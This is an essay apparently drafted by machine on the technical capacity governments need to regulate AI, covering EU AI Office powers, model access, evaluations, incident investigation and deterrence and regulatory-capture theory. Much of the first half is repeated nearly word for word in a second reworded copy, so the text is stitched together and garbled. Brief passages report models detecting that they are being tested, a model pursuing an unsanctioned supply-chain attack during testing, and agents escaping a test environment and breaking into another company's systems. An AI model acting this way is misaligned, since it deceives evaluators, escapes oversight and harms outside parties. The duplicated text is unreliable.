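# Technical capacity of government bodies as a precondition for credible AI regulation

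## What does a government need technical skill for when it regulates AI?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence by setting duties for the companies that build or use it and having a public agency check that they comply. These checks are very new for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, access the models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission presented a new enforcement team of 38 people two days before these powers took effect.

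AI companies know far more about their systems than any government team does. They trained the models, they hold the logs, and they know which tests they ran and which they dropped. Economists call this information asymmetry, where a regulated firm knows more than its regulator about its product, costs and risks. All regulators face some of it, but the gap is unusually large in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator has no independent way to find out which systems a developer runs internally or what those systems can do.

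An agency that regulates AI may need its own technical specialists, as many people assume, but this is hard to judge without knowing what work they would do.

### Capacity and credibility

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, whether on tax collection, vaccination or AI. Technical capacity is narrower and consists of the people, model access, computing power and know-how that let a public body examine an AI system and judge its developer's claims. Even excellent researchers cannot examine much if they lack access to the model or the computing power to run it.

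In-house capacity is the technical capacity of a body's own employees, as opposed to skill it buys or borrows. The AI Office, for example, can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel adds to the Office's technical capacity but not to its in-house capacity.

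Regulation is credible in one sense if firms believe that the agency will find and punish breaches, and in another if firms and the public believe that its decisions will be competent and consistent. An agency can have one kind of credibility without the other. It might frighten firms by imposing a large fine after every newspaper scandal, without anybody trusting its judgement. An agency with careful, fair rulings but no means of detecting breaches would earn respect, but firms could safely ignore it. A company deciding whether to skip a test cares mostly about detection, while a company wondering whether an expensive safety programme will satisfy the regulator cares mostly about competence.

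### Three kinds of public body

How much skill a body needs also depends on what it can do with its findings. The AI Office is a regulator with legal powers. The national market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU law, are also regulators with legal powers, and they cover most other AI systems.

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates AI models but has no power to compel or punish developers. It sits inside a government department and says it exists because responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". It produces knowledge, and the UK government says it will use the institute's trends report to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers. Such a body can be very skilled and still depend on developers to share their models voluntarily.

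For some existing sector regulators, AI is an extra duty. New York legislators gave the state's Department of Financial Services the job of receiving disclosure statements from large frontier developers. The US Federal Trade Commission and Consumer Product Safety Commission have both said that their older powers extend to AI. Sitaraman and Eyre, writing about US federal agencies in 2023, argued that old laws apply to new technology, but that an agency must understand the technology to work out how, and so may need a technical "consult". These bodies usually have the opposite problem to the testing institute's. They know how to open and win a case, but may have nobody who can tell whether an algorithm could have avoided the bias in question.

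### From the rule to the first request

Discussions of the division of labour usually start from *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical state of the art. It found that governments were relying on tools that did not exist. For instance, the EU and the United States both wanted developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method for verifying that such a run was under way. The paper names three tasks for which governments need experts: informing priorities, turning them into concrete and verifiable requirements, and enforcing those requirements.

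The paper argues its case without testing it, and acknowledges that there was little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were. Some of the texts it surveyed are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the main American one, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The three tasks still hold up well. Enforcement has changed the most. In 2024 it was mostly proposals, but it now has procedures, deadlines and cases, so it is worth splitting into finer steps.

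Suppose an American developer wants to sell a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in Europe.

A government first needs technical skill to write the rule that decides which models carry special duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the most important trigger in practice is the amount of computation used in training. The Commission presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Choosing such a threshold requires people who understand what makes models more capable, but it requires no access to any particular model and almost no computing power.

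The threshold can become outdated, though. Caputo observed that developers were turning to "reasoning" systems, which perform better when they compute for longer while answering, so a count of training operations may miss the source of their capability. Caputo's larger premise, that bigger training runs were reaching their limits, was disputed even then, but the narrower point looks sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), attributes substantial recent gains to methods applied after the main training run and to extra computing during use. An agency with nobody following these changes would keep enforcing a threshold that no longer identified the models it was meant to cover.

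If regulators misjudge a technology's risk when they classify it, it can avoid every later check. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in two crashes. The software was classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. The case illustrates how this can happen, but it does not isolate the effect of skill, because limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

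How much a rule's writer has to know depends on how detailed the rule is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice between high-level principles and specific rules. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US trade commissioner quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), held that a regulator needs more detailed knowledge the more prescriptive the regulation and the more complex the industry. That seems right about drafting, but a broad principle mostly postpones the work, since someone must still decide whether a particular developer, with a particular model, has met it.

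Next the developer submits a safety report, its own account of what the model can do and why the risk is acceptable. Reading one takes time and a good deal of experience, but no computing power. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the most important item in such a document may not be near the front. The item that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats as most serious was in Section 4. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

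An even harder task is noticing when an argument has less evidence behind it than it seems to. In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published a review of one section of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk from AI automating research and development. Anthropic's models had "saturated" most of the relevant tests, scoring so high that the tests were no longer very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore based its conclusion primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. An official working from a checklist would have recorded that a capability assessment had been done, without examining the evidence behind it.

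METR also needed more than the public text. For an earlier pilot review, it received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the company's internal critique and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. Without that access, METR could have raised informed doubts but not resolved them.

To request documents, the agency needs legal power, lawyers to draft the request, and somebody who knows what a developer is likely to have on file. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, with additional questions for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm. If the agency's questions are vague, the answers will be too, and it won't get information it didn't think to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps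 in AI Regulation* points out that, for systems a developer uses only internally, the power to demand information depends on knowing whom to ask about what, which the regulator doesn't know.

Regulators can also learn only so much from documents. In an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Verifying the results, at least, requires access to the model.

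### Inside the model

The European Commission now has quite broad legal powers to access AI models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which a customer's software sends a model questions and gets answers. It may also ask for the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), the machines that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The request can cover every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

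The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The decision may also set minimum speeds and volumes, which matter if a test needs thousands of runs. Someone at the agency must therefore know what the test will require before seeing the model. If the agency asks for too little, its testers will have to work through a slow public interface, but if it asks for everything, it invites a dispute over trade secrets to get model weights it may be unable to run or store securely.

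Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what each resource is worth. They trained small neural networks to play the auditor and varied how far each could see into the target model, how many queries it could make and how large it was, their stand-in for computing power. The answer depended on the task:

| What the auditor had to find | What helped most |
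|---|---|
| Difference in a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and computing; inside access mattered less |
| Whether the developer had swapped in a false answer | Inside access, which was decisive |
| Whether a language model was lying | The first step into the model's internal layers; queries and computing helped modestly |

Extra access did not always help the auditor with kinds of lies it had not trained on, but extra computing did. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment, and the third used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so we can't assume the exact trade-offs hold for a frontier model. Even for frontier models, though, I expect anyone in the field would agree that "full access" is the wrong thing to negotiate over in the abstract.

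## What does a government need technical skill for when it regulates AI?

Governments regulate AI by setting duties for the companies that build or use it and having a public agency check that they comply. This checking is very new for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission presented a new enforcement team of 38 people two days before these powers took effect.

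AI companies know far more about their systems than any government team does. They trained the models, they hold the logs, and they know which tests they ran and which they dropped. Economists call it information asymmetry when a regulated firm knows more than its regulator about its product, costs and risks. Every regulator faces some of this, but the gap is unusually large in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator has no independent way to find out which systems a developer runs internally, let alone what those systems can do.

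It is hard to judge whether an agency that regulates AI needs its own specialists without knowing what work they would do. Many people think the need is obvious, and they may be right.

### Capacity and credibility

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, whether on tax collection, vaccination or AI. Technical capacity is narrower and consists of the people, model access, computing power and know-how that let a public body examine an AI system and judge its developer's claims. Even ten excellent researchers cannot examine much without both access to the model and the computing power to run it.

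In-house capacity is the technical capacity of a body's own employees, as opposed to skill it buys or borrows. For example, the AI Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel adds to the Office's technical capacity but not to its in-house capacity.

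"Credible" can mean that firms believe the agency will find breaches and punish them, or that firms and the public believe its decisions will be competent and consistent. An agency can have one kind of credibility without the other. It might frighten firms by handing out a large fine after every newspaper scandal, even if nobody trusted its judgement. If it made careful, fair rulings but had no means of detecting breaches, it would earn respect, but firms could safely ignore it. Companies care mostly about detection when deciding whether to skip a test, and mostly about competence when wondering whether an expensive safety programme will satisfy the regulator.

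### Three kinds of public body

How a body uses its technical skill depends on what it can do with its findings. The AI Office is a regulator with legal powers, as are the national market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU law and oversee most other AI systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, evaluates AI models but has no power to compel or punish. It explains its founding by saying that responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". The UK government says it will use the knowledge the institute produces to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers. Such a body can be very skilled and still depend on developers to provide their models voluntarily.

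For some existing sector regulators, AI is an extra duty. New York legislators gave the state's Department of Financial Services the job of receiving disclosure statements from large frontier developers. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission have both said that their older powers extend to AI. Sitaraman and Eyre argued in 2023 that old laws apply to new technology, but that working out how they apply requires understanding it, so an agency may need a technical "consult". Unlike the testing institute, these bodies tend to know how to open a case and win it, but they may have nobody who can say whether a developer could have corrected the bias in an algorithm.

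### From the rule to the first request

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) name three tasks for which governments need technical experts: informing priorities, turning those priorities into concrete and verifiable requirements, and enforcing the requirements. Their paper, *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical state of the art, and found that governments were relying on tools that did not exist. For instance, both the EU and the United States wanted developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method for verifying that such a run was under way.

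The paper concedes that there was little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were, and it is best read as an argument. Some of the texts it surveyed are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the main American one, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The three tasks still hold up well. Enforcement has changed most. In 2024 it was largely at the proposal stage, but it now has procedures, deadlines and cases, so it is worth splitting into finer steps.

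Suppose an American developer wants to sell a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in Europe.

Somebody first has to write the rule that decides which models carry special duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger that probably matters most in practice is the amount of computation used in training. The Commission presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Choosing such a threshold requires people who understand what makes models more capable, but it requires no access to any particular model and almost no computing power.

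A threshold based on training operations can become outdated, though. Caputo observed that developers were turning to "reasoning" systems, which perform better when they compute for longer as they answer, so a count of training operations may miss the source of the capability. Caputo's broader premise, that larger training runs were reaching their limits, was disputed even then, but the narrower point looks sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by Xavier (2026) in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, attributes substantial recent gains to methods that developers apply after the main training run and to extra computing during use. An agency with no staff following these changes would keep enforcing a threshold that no longer identified the models its drafters meant to cover.

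If regulators misjudge a technology at this stage, it can escape every later check. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes that grounded the aircraft. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also played a part, so the case shows how poor technical understanding can weaken oversight but does not isolate the effect of skill.

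Governments need more technical knowledge to write detailed rules than to write broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice between the two. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), held that a regulator needs more detailed knowledge the more prescriptive the regulation and the more complex the industry. That seems right about drafting, but a broad principle mostly postpones the technical work, since someone must still decide whether a particular developer has met it with a particular model.

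Next the developer submits a safety report, its own account of what the model can do and why the risk is acceptable. Reading one takes time and a good deal of experience, but no computing power. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the most important item in such a document may not be near the front. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* rates an item in Section 4 as the most serious. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

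It is harder still to notice that an argument rests on less evidence than it seems to. In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published a review of one section of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk from AI automating research and development. Anthropic's models had "saturated" most of the relevant tests, scoring so high that the tests were no longer very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore based its conclusion primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. An official working from a checklist would have recorded that the report included a capability assessment without examining the evidence behind it.

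METR also needed more than the public text. For an earlier pilot review, it received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the company's internal critique and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. Without that access, even a skilled reader can only raise informed doubts.

To request documents, an agency needs legal power, lawyers to draft the request, and somebody who knows what a developer is likely to have on file. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm. Vague questions get vague answers, and the agency won't learn what it doesn't think to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that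 a regulator can't use its power to demand information about systems a developer uses only internally unless it knows whom to ask, and it lacks that knowledge.

Documents also give regulators only limited evidence. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complained that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Verifying the results, at least, requires access to the model.

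### Inside the model

The European Commission now has fairly broad legal powers to access AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which a customer's software sends a model questions and gets answers. It may also request the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The request can cover every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

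The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The decision may also set minimum speeds and volumes, which matter a lot if a test needs thousands of runs. Someone at the agency must therefore know what the test will require before seeing the model. Testers will lose time to a slow interface if the agency asks for too little, while asking for everything invites a dispute over trade secrets to obtain weights that the agency may have no hardware to run and no secure place to keep.

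In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much each of these resources helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which stood in for computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. For detecting lies in language models, initial access to the internal layers was crucial, and further access mattered much less. When the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

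The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built for the purpose, and the third used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact trade-offs are not a reliable guide to frontier models. But the resources can probably still partly substitute for one another, which gives an agency that knows what it is testing for room to bargain.

Once the agency has access to a model, it can run a model evaluation, which is structured testing of what the model can do and how it behaves. This is the expensive step. Testing for help with biological weapons takes biologists as well as machine-learning engineers, testing for cyberattacks takes security specialists, and long tasks that the model must attempt hundreds of times take a lot of computing power. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), people who can evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on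 their own, are even scarcer than other AI specialists. A cheaper option is to check the developer's evaluations by reading transcripts, rerunning a sample and asking how hard the testers tried. An agency that can do neither cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

In 2024 Reuel and colleagues reported that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risks. Part of the problem now is that models become too capable for existing tests to measure, as with Anthropic's saturated tests. Models are also becoming "eval-aware", in Goyal and colleagues' phrase, which means they can detect that they are being tested. Developers of systemic-risk models must test with tools that reflect "the state of the art", so the officials who check compliance have to know current methods.

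Testing AI models also carries risks. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an examination of an incident there in which the Anthropic model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that others rely on. If this can happen to specialists, an agency without security engineers probably should not run powerful agents.

### When something goes wrong

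A model can pass testing and still do something it should not have months later. In summer 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

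SB 53, California's frontier AI law, defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Uuk writes that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

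Those are reasonable questions, but the answers come from the companies. To check them, an investigator needs the logs, the exact version of the model, enough computing power to replay what happened, and people who can reconstruct an intrusion from its traces. Without these, the official account of an incident is just the developer's account. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that oversight in general requires reviewers with expertise, authority, and real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation.

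The agency then has to order a fix. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Short of that, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, but it needs staff who can judge whether the proposed remedy works. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute tested filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once users train the model further. An agency that did not know this could order filtering and close the case while the risk remained. Checking a remedy also takes computing power, because the agency must test the model again after the change.

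Urgency makes the judgement harder. The Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure if the evidence looks sufficient at first sight (a prima facie finding). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that any supervisor with this power needs technical advice from outside the laboratory and rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. It also recommends recording decisions not to act, because the most familiar failure in banking is to hold a power and never use it. Officials who cannot tell a serious warning from a false alarm have a reason to leave the power unused.

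Finally, the Commission needs technical skill to defend its findings against the developer's challenge. Before it can impose a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer's outside technical experts may, as a rule, see the Commission's file without redactions. They will check every test the agency ran for badly set-up tools and results they cannot reproduce, and the dispute may end up before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

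The agency needs no new model access at this point if it kept good records, and little computing beyond an occasional rerun. It does need staff who can explain the tests to judges, quite possibly years later, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and investigative steps restart that period. If the one person who understood the evaluation has left, the agency can lose in court even when its decision was correct.

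### How many people this takes

All the inputs in this rough calculation are invented. A hypothetical agency reads 40 safety reports, runs 10 evaluations and investigates 20 incidents in one year.

| Task | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Person-weeks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Evaluations | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Incidents | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| All | | | 600 |

If one person works 40 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, 600 person-weeks of work require the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. Deeper evaluations that took three times as long, at 120 person-weeks each, would raise the total to 1,400 person-weeks, or 35 staff. Tripling the time for each safety report instead would raise the number of staff to only 21, and tripling the time for each incident would raise it to 19. If the agency ran no evaluations and accepted developers' results without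 checking them, it would need five.

So the number of staff an agency needs depends mainly on how much it checks for itself, and much less on how many companies it supervises or how many pages they send in. This result partly reflects the invented inputs, in which evaluations make up two thirds of the workload. But only quite different inputs would reverse it, because testing a model takes much more work than reading about one.

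The total leaves out rule-writing, document requests, orders and litigation. It also treats people as interchangeable, but a biologist cannot fill in for a security engineer when three incidents arrive in the same week. Automation may reduce the number of people needed. In Britain, the Mills Review has recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, develop a supervisory model that uses AI agents.

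Even an agency of 35 people would be small. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms build frontier systems, the law can follow what they do without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. The headcount calculation tends to support that. Recruitment is harder, because most of the 35 would have to be people the developers also want to hire.

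## Why would a regulator without its own experts not be believed?

A developer considering skipping an expensive test has to guess what an agency's staff would notice. It can judge from past cases, the agency's job adverts and the questions officials ask in meetings. Economists and political scientists have several theories about what happens when firms expect the agency to notice very little. They also have theories about a weak agency's relationship with the legislature that created it, but these are less directly relevant to firms' behaviour.

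### The expected fine

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) offers the simplest theory, which treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money elsewhere. A higher probability of conviction or a heavier punishment makes the offence less attractive. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime, so it readily applies to a company that breaks a safety rule.

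Becker's model has a single probability of conviction. For a technical regulator it helps to split this in two, because inspectors can visit a firm and miss what is in front of them. Let *a* be the chance that the agency inspects, *d* the chance that an inspection finds the breach, *F* the fine and *G* the firm's gain from breaking the rule. A firm that cares only about average outcomes complies if

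*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

Under the AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €300 million. Suppose it would save €60 million by skipping a safety programme, and the agency inspects half of all developers. If inspectors find one in five breaches at the developers they inspect, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.2 × €300 million, or €30 million, which is less than the developer saves. If they find three in five, the expected fine is €90 million, and skipping the programme loses money. The developer breaks even when the detection rate, *d*, is 0.4.

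Technical skill raises *d*, the chance of detecting a breach. In Becker's terms, the more a government spends on police, courts and specialised equipment, the easier it is to discover offences, and techniques such as fingerprinting make the same level of enforcement cheaper. Officials with no training in machine learning could still visit half the developers every year, but they would find few breaches. Developers act on their own estimate of *d*, so an agency's skill deters them only if they know about it, and a weak agency can deter them by appearing skilled until its first bad case.

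Under the formula, skill also has limits. Since *d* can't exceed 1, an agency that inspects half of all developers can't deter a breach worth more than €150 million, however good its staff are. If *F* is zero, the expected fine is zero at any level of skill. A testing institute with no power to punish is roughly in this position, although bad publicity may harm a developer.

Inspectors can also find breaches that aren't there. Suppose they have a probability *w* of wrongly accusing a compliant firm they inspect. Complying then reduces the firm's expected fine by only *a* × (*d* − *w*) × *F*. With *d* at 0.6 and *w* at 0.1, that is €75 million, which is still enough to deter cheating. With *w* at 0.3, it drops to €45 million and cheating is profitable again. So an agency can't make itself credible just by accusing more firms, and poor judgement weakens deterrence as well as respect for the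 agency.

Becker's own analysis seems to imply that a government without AI specialists could raise its fines instead of hiring any. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and deter the same amount of crime for less money. At the limit, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily.

In the example, though, if inspectors found only one breach in twenty, the fine would need to be €2.4 billion, or 24 percent of turnover, which is eight times the legal maximum. Becker also pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market has a similar problem. If withdrawal would cost the developer €1 billion, the break-even *d* falls to 0.12, but only if the developer believes the Commission would use the power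 even though its officials might struggle to defend their evidence in court.

It is less clear whether companies respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size. Becker cites work on seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and car theft, which found that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his model, this means that the offenders liked risk. A cautious company board could well respond more to the size of the fine.

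### What the firm knows about its own costs

The deterrence formula assumes that the rule is clear and that somebody can establish whether a firm broke it. Many disputes are instead about how much a firm can reasonably do. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their model, a regulator pays a firm to provide a service and can read its accounts, but can't tell whether high costs come from difficult circumstances or lack of effort. A firm in easy circumstances therefore gains by claiming that they are difficult.

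A hypothetical example shows how much the claim is worth. Before any cost-cutting, a low-cost firm needs €90 million to provide the service and a high-cost firm needs €100 million. Cutting costs by €*e* million takes effort, and the regulator has to pay the firm a fee of at least €*e*²/40 million to make up for it. The best cut for either firm is €20 million, with a fee of €10 million. A regulator that can tell the firms apart therefore pays the low-cost firm €80 million in total and the high-cost firm €90 million.

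If the regulator can't tell the two firms apart, the low-cost firm can claim to be the high-cost one. It then only has to bring its cost down to €80 million, a cut of €10 million that takes effort worth €2.5 million. It still collects the €10 million fee, so it keeps €7.5 million, which economists call an information rent.

The regulator could pay the low-cost firm an extra €7.5 million to tell the truth, or it could make lying less profitable by demanding less from any firm that reports high costs. If such a firm has to cut only €10 million, for a fee of €2.5 million, a low-cost firm gains €2.5 million by lying. But a firm whose costs really are high then cuts too little.

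| What the regulator does | Pays low-cost firm (€m) | Pays high-cost firm (€m) | Average if both are equally likely (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which firm it faces | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Doesn't know, and pays for honesty | 87.5 | 90 | 88.75 |
| Doesn't know, and demands less from firms reporting high costs | 82.5 | 92.5 | 87.5 |

With these figures, €87.5 million is the best an uninformed regulator can do. An expert who could always identify the firm's type would save the regulator €2.5 million on average, so the regulator should pay no more than that for the expert.

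Regulators don't pay AI developers to be safe, so a developer that knows more than its regulator gains leniency from that advantage rather than money. It can say that a test is infeasible or that a safeguard would ruin the product. Officials who can't judge such claims must either accept them from every firm or reject them and risk demanding the impossible from an honest one. They will probably end up with rules that suit whichever firm reports the most difficulty.

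The model assumes that even an uninformed regulator knows both possible cost levels, the odds of each and exactly how effort turns into savings. An agency with no specialists in a new industry knows none of these things, so its losses are presumably larger than in the model. The source of the information doesn't matter in the model, so a consultant, an auditor or a rival developer would do as well as an employee, as long as the regulator could trust what they told it. The model therefore supports the case for technical capacity but leaves open whether that capacity has to be in-house.

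### Capture without bribery

An agency that can't do its own analysis often uses the industry's. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Engstrom (2013) outlines the classic account, in which a rule may cost each of a few firms a great deal but benefit each member of the public only a little, so the firms organise and the public doesn't. In newer theories, an industry can also persuade regulators to see things its way. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* divides the forms of capture relevant to AI into material capture (through donations and job offers), cultural capture and information capture.

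The term information capture comes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. Her paper *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argued that firms can win by sending an agency too much information, as well as by hiding it. US administrative law doesn't limit what participants in rulemaking may submit. Judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, so officials have to deal with everything submitted, and a firm loses little by including every study and objection it has. Courts developed these doctrines to keep decisions in the open, but Wagner wrote that in practice only the best-informed insiders can follow the decisions, and those insiders tend to work for industry.

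Von Knebel adds that firms can share only the evidence that suits them. An agency needs somewhat different skills for the two problems. Staff who know the field can read a long submission quickly and skip most of it, but to spot a missing experiment they need to know which experiments a competent developer would have run.

Wagner wrote about American rulemaking, where the duty to answer comments causes much of the harm, and blamed Congress and the courts for not requiring any filtering. A legislature can provide some filtering through procedural rules, without hiring anyone. The 50-page limit on a developer's reply to the Commission's preliminary findings is one such filter, but an incomplete one because annexes don't count towards the limit.

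Cultural capture is harder to identify. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2013) tried to explain why American financial regulators had been so friendly to the banks before 2008. According to ProMarket, Kwak thought the industry had persuaded agencies that deregulation was in the public interest. Regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they have personal relationships with, see as part of their own group, or regard as higher in status. This influence doesn't require a bribe, and regulators may sincerely believe they decided independently.

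That also makes the theory very difficult to test. Kwak found that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak fully conceded the problem, since regulators always have several possible reasons for a decision and nobody collects data on their social lives. An AI case that von Knebel describes is ambiguous in the same way, because industry members may have either captured the European Union's expert group on AI guidelines or convinced it. The group, which had four ethicists among its 52 members, dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance after industry representatives asked for a "positive vision".

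Officials may also go easy on firms because they are afraid of looking foolish. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises a model by Leaver in which a regulator wants to make the right decision but also to seem competent to an evaluator, such as a manager, a politician or a future employer. Officials who can't defend a technical finding have a reason to avoid decisions that would make the firm complain in public, and a developer that understands this can expect leniency without lobbying for it.

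Even a captured agency may be better than none. Von Knebel uses a distinction from Carpenter and Moss (2013) between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which produces policy well short of what was achievable. Dependence on industry analysis could lead to either, so these theories don't imply that a government should wait for experts before it regulates.

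### Weak agencies and their legislatures

An agency also has to persuade politicians to give it powers. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, modelled a legislature that writes a law, a president who may veto it and a bureaucrat who carries it out. The bureaucrat aims at some policy and misses by a random amount. The largest possible miss measures the bureaucrat's incapacity. If the result falls outside what the law allows, the bureaucrat may face a penalty.

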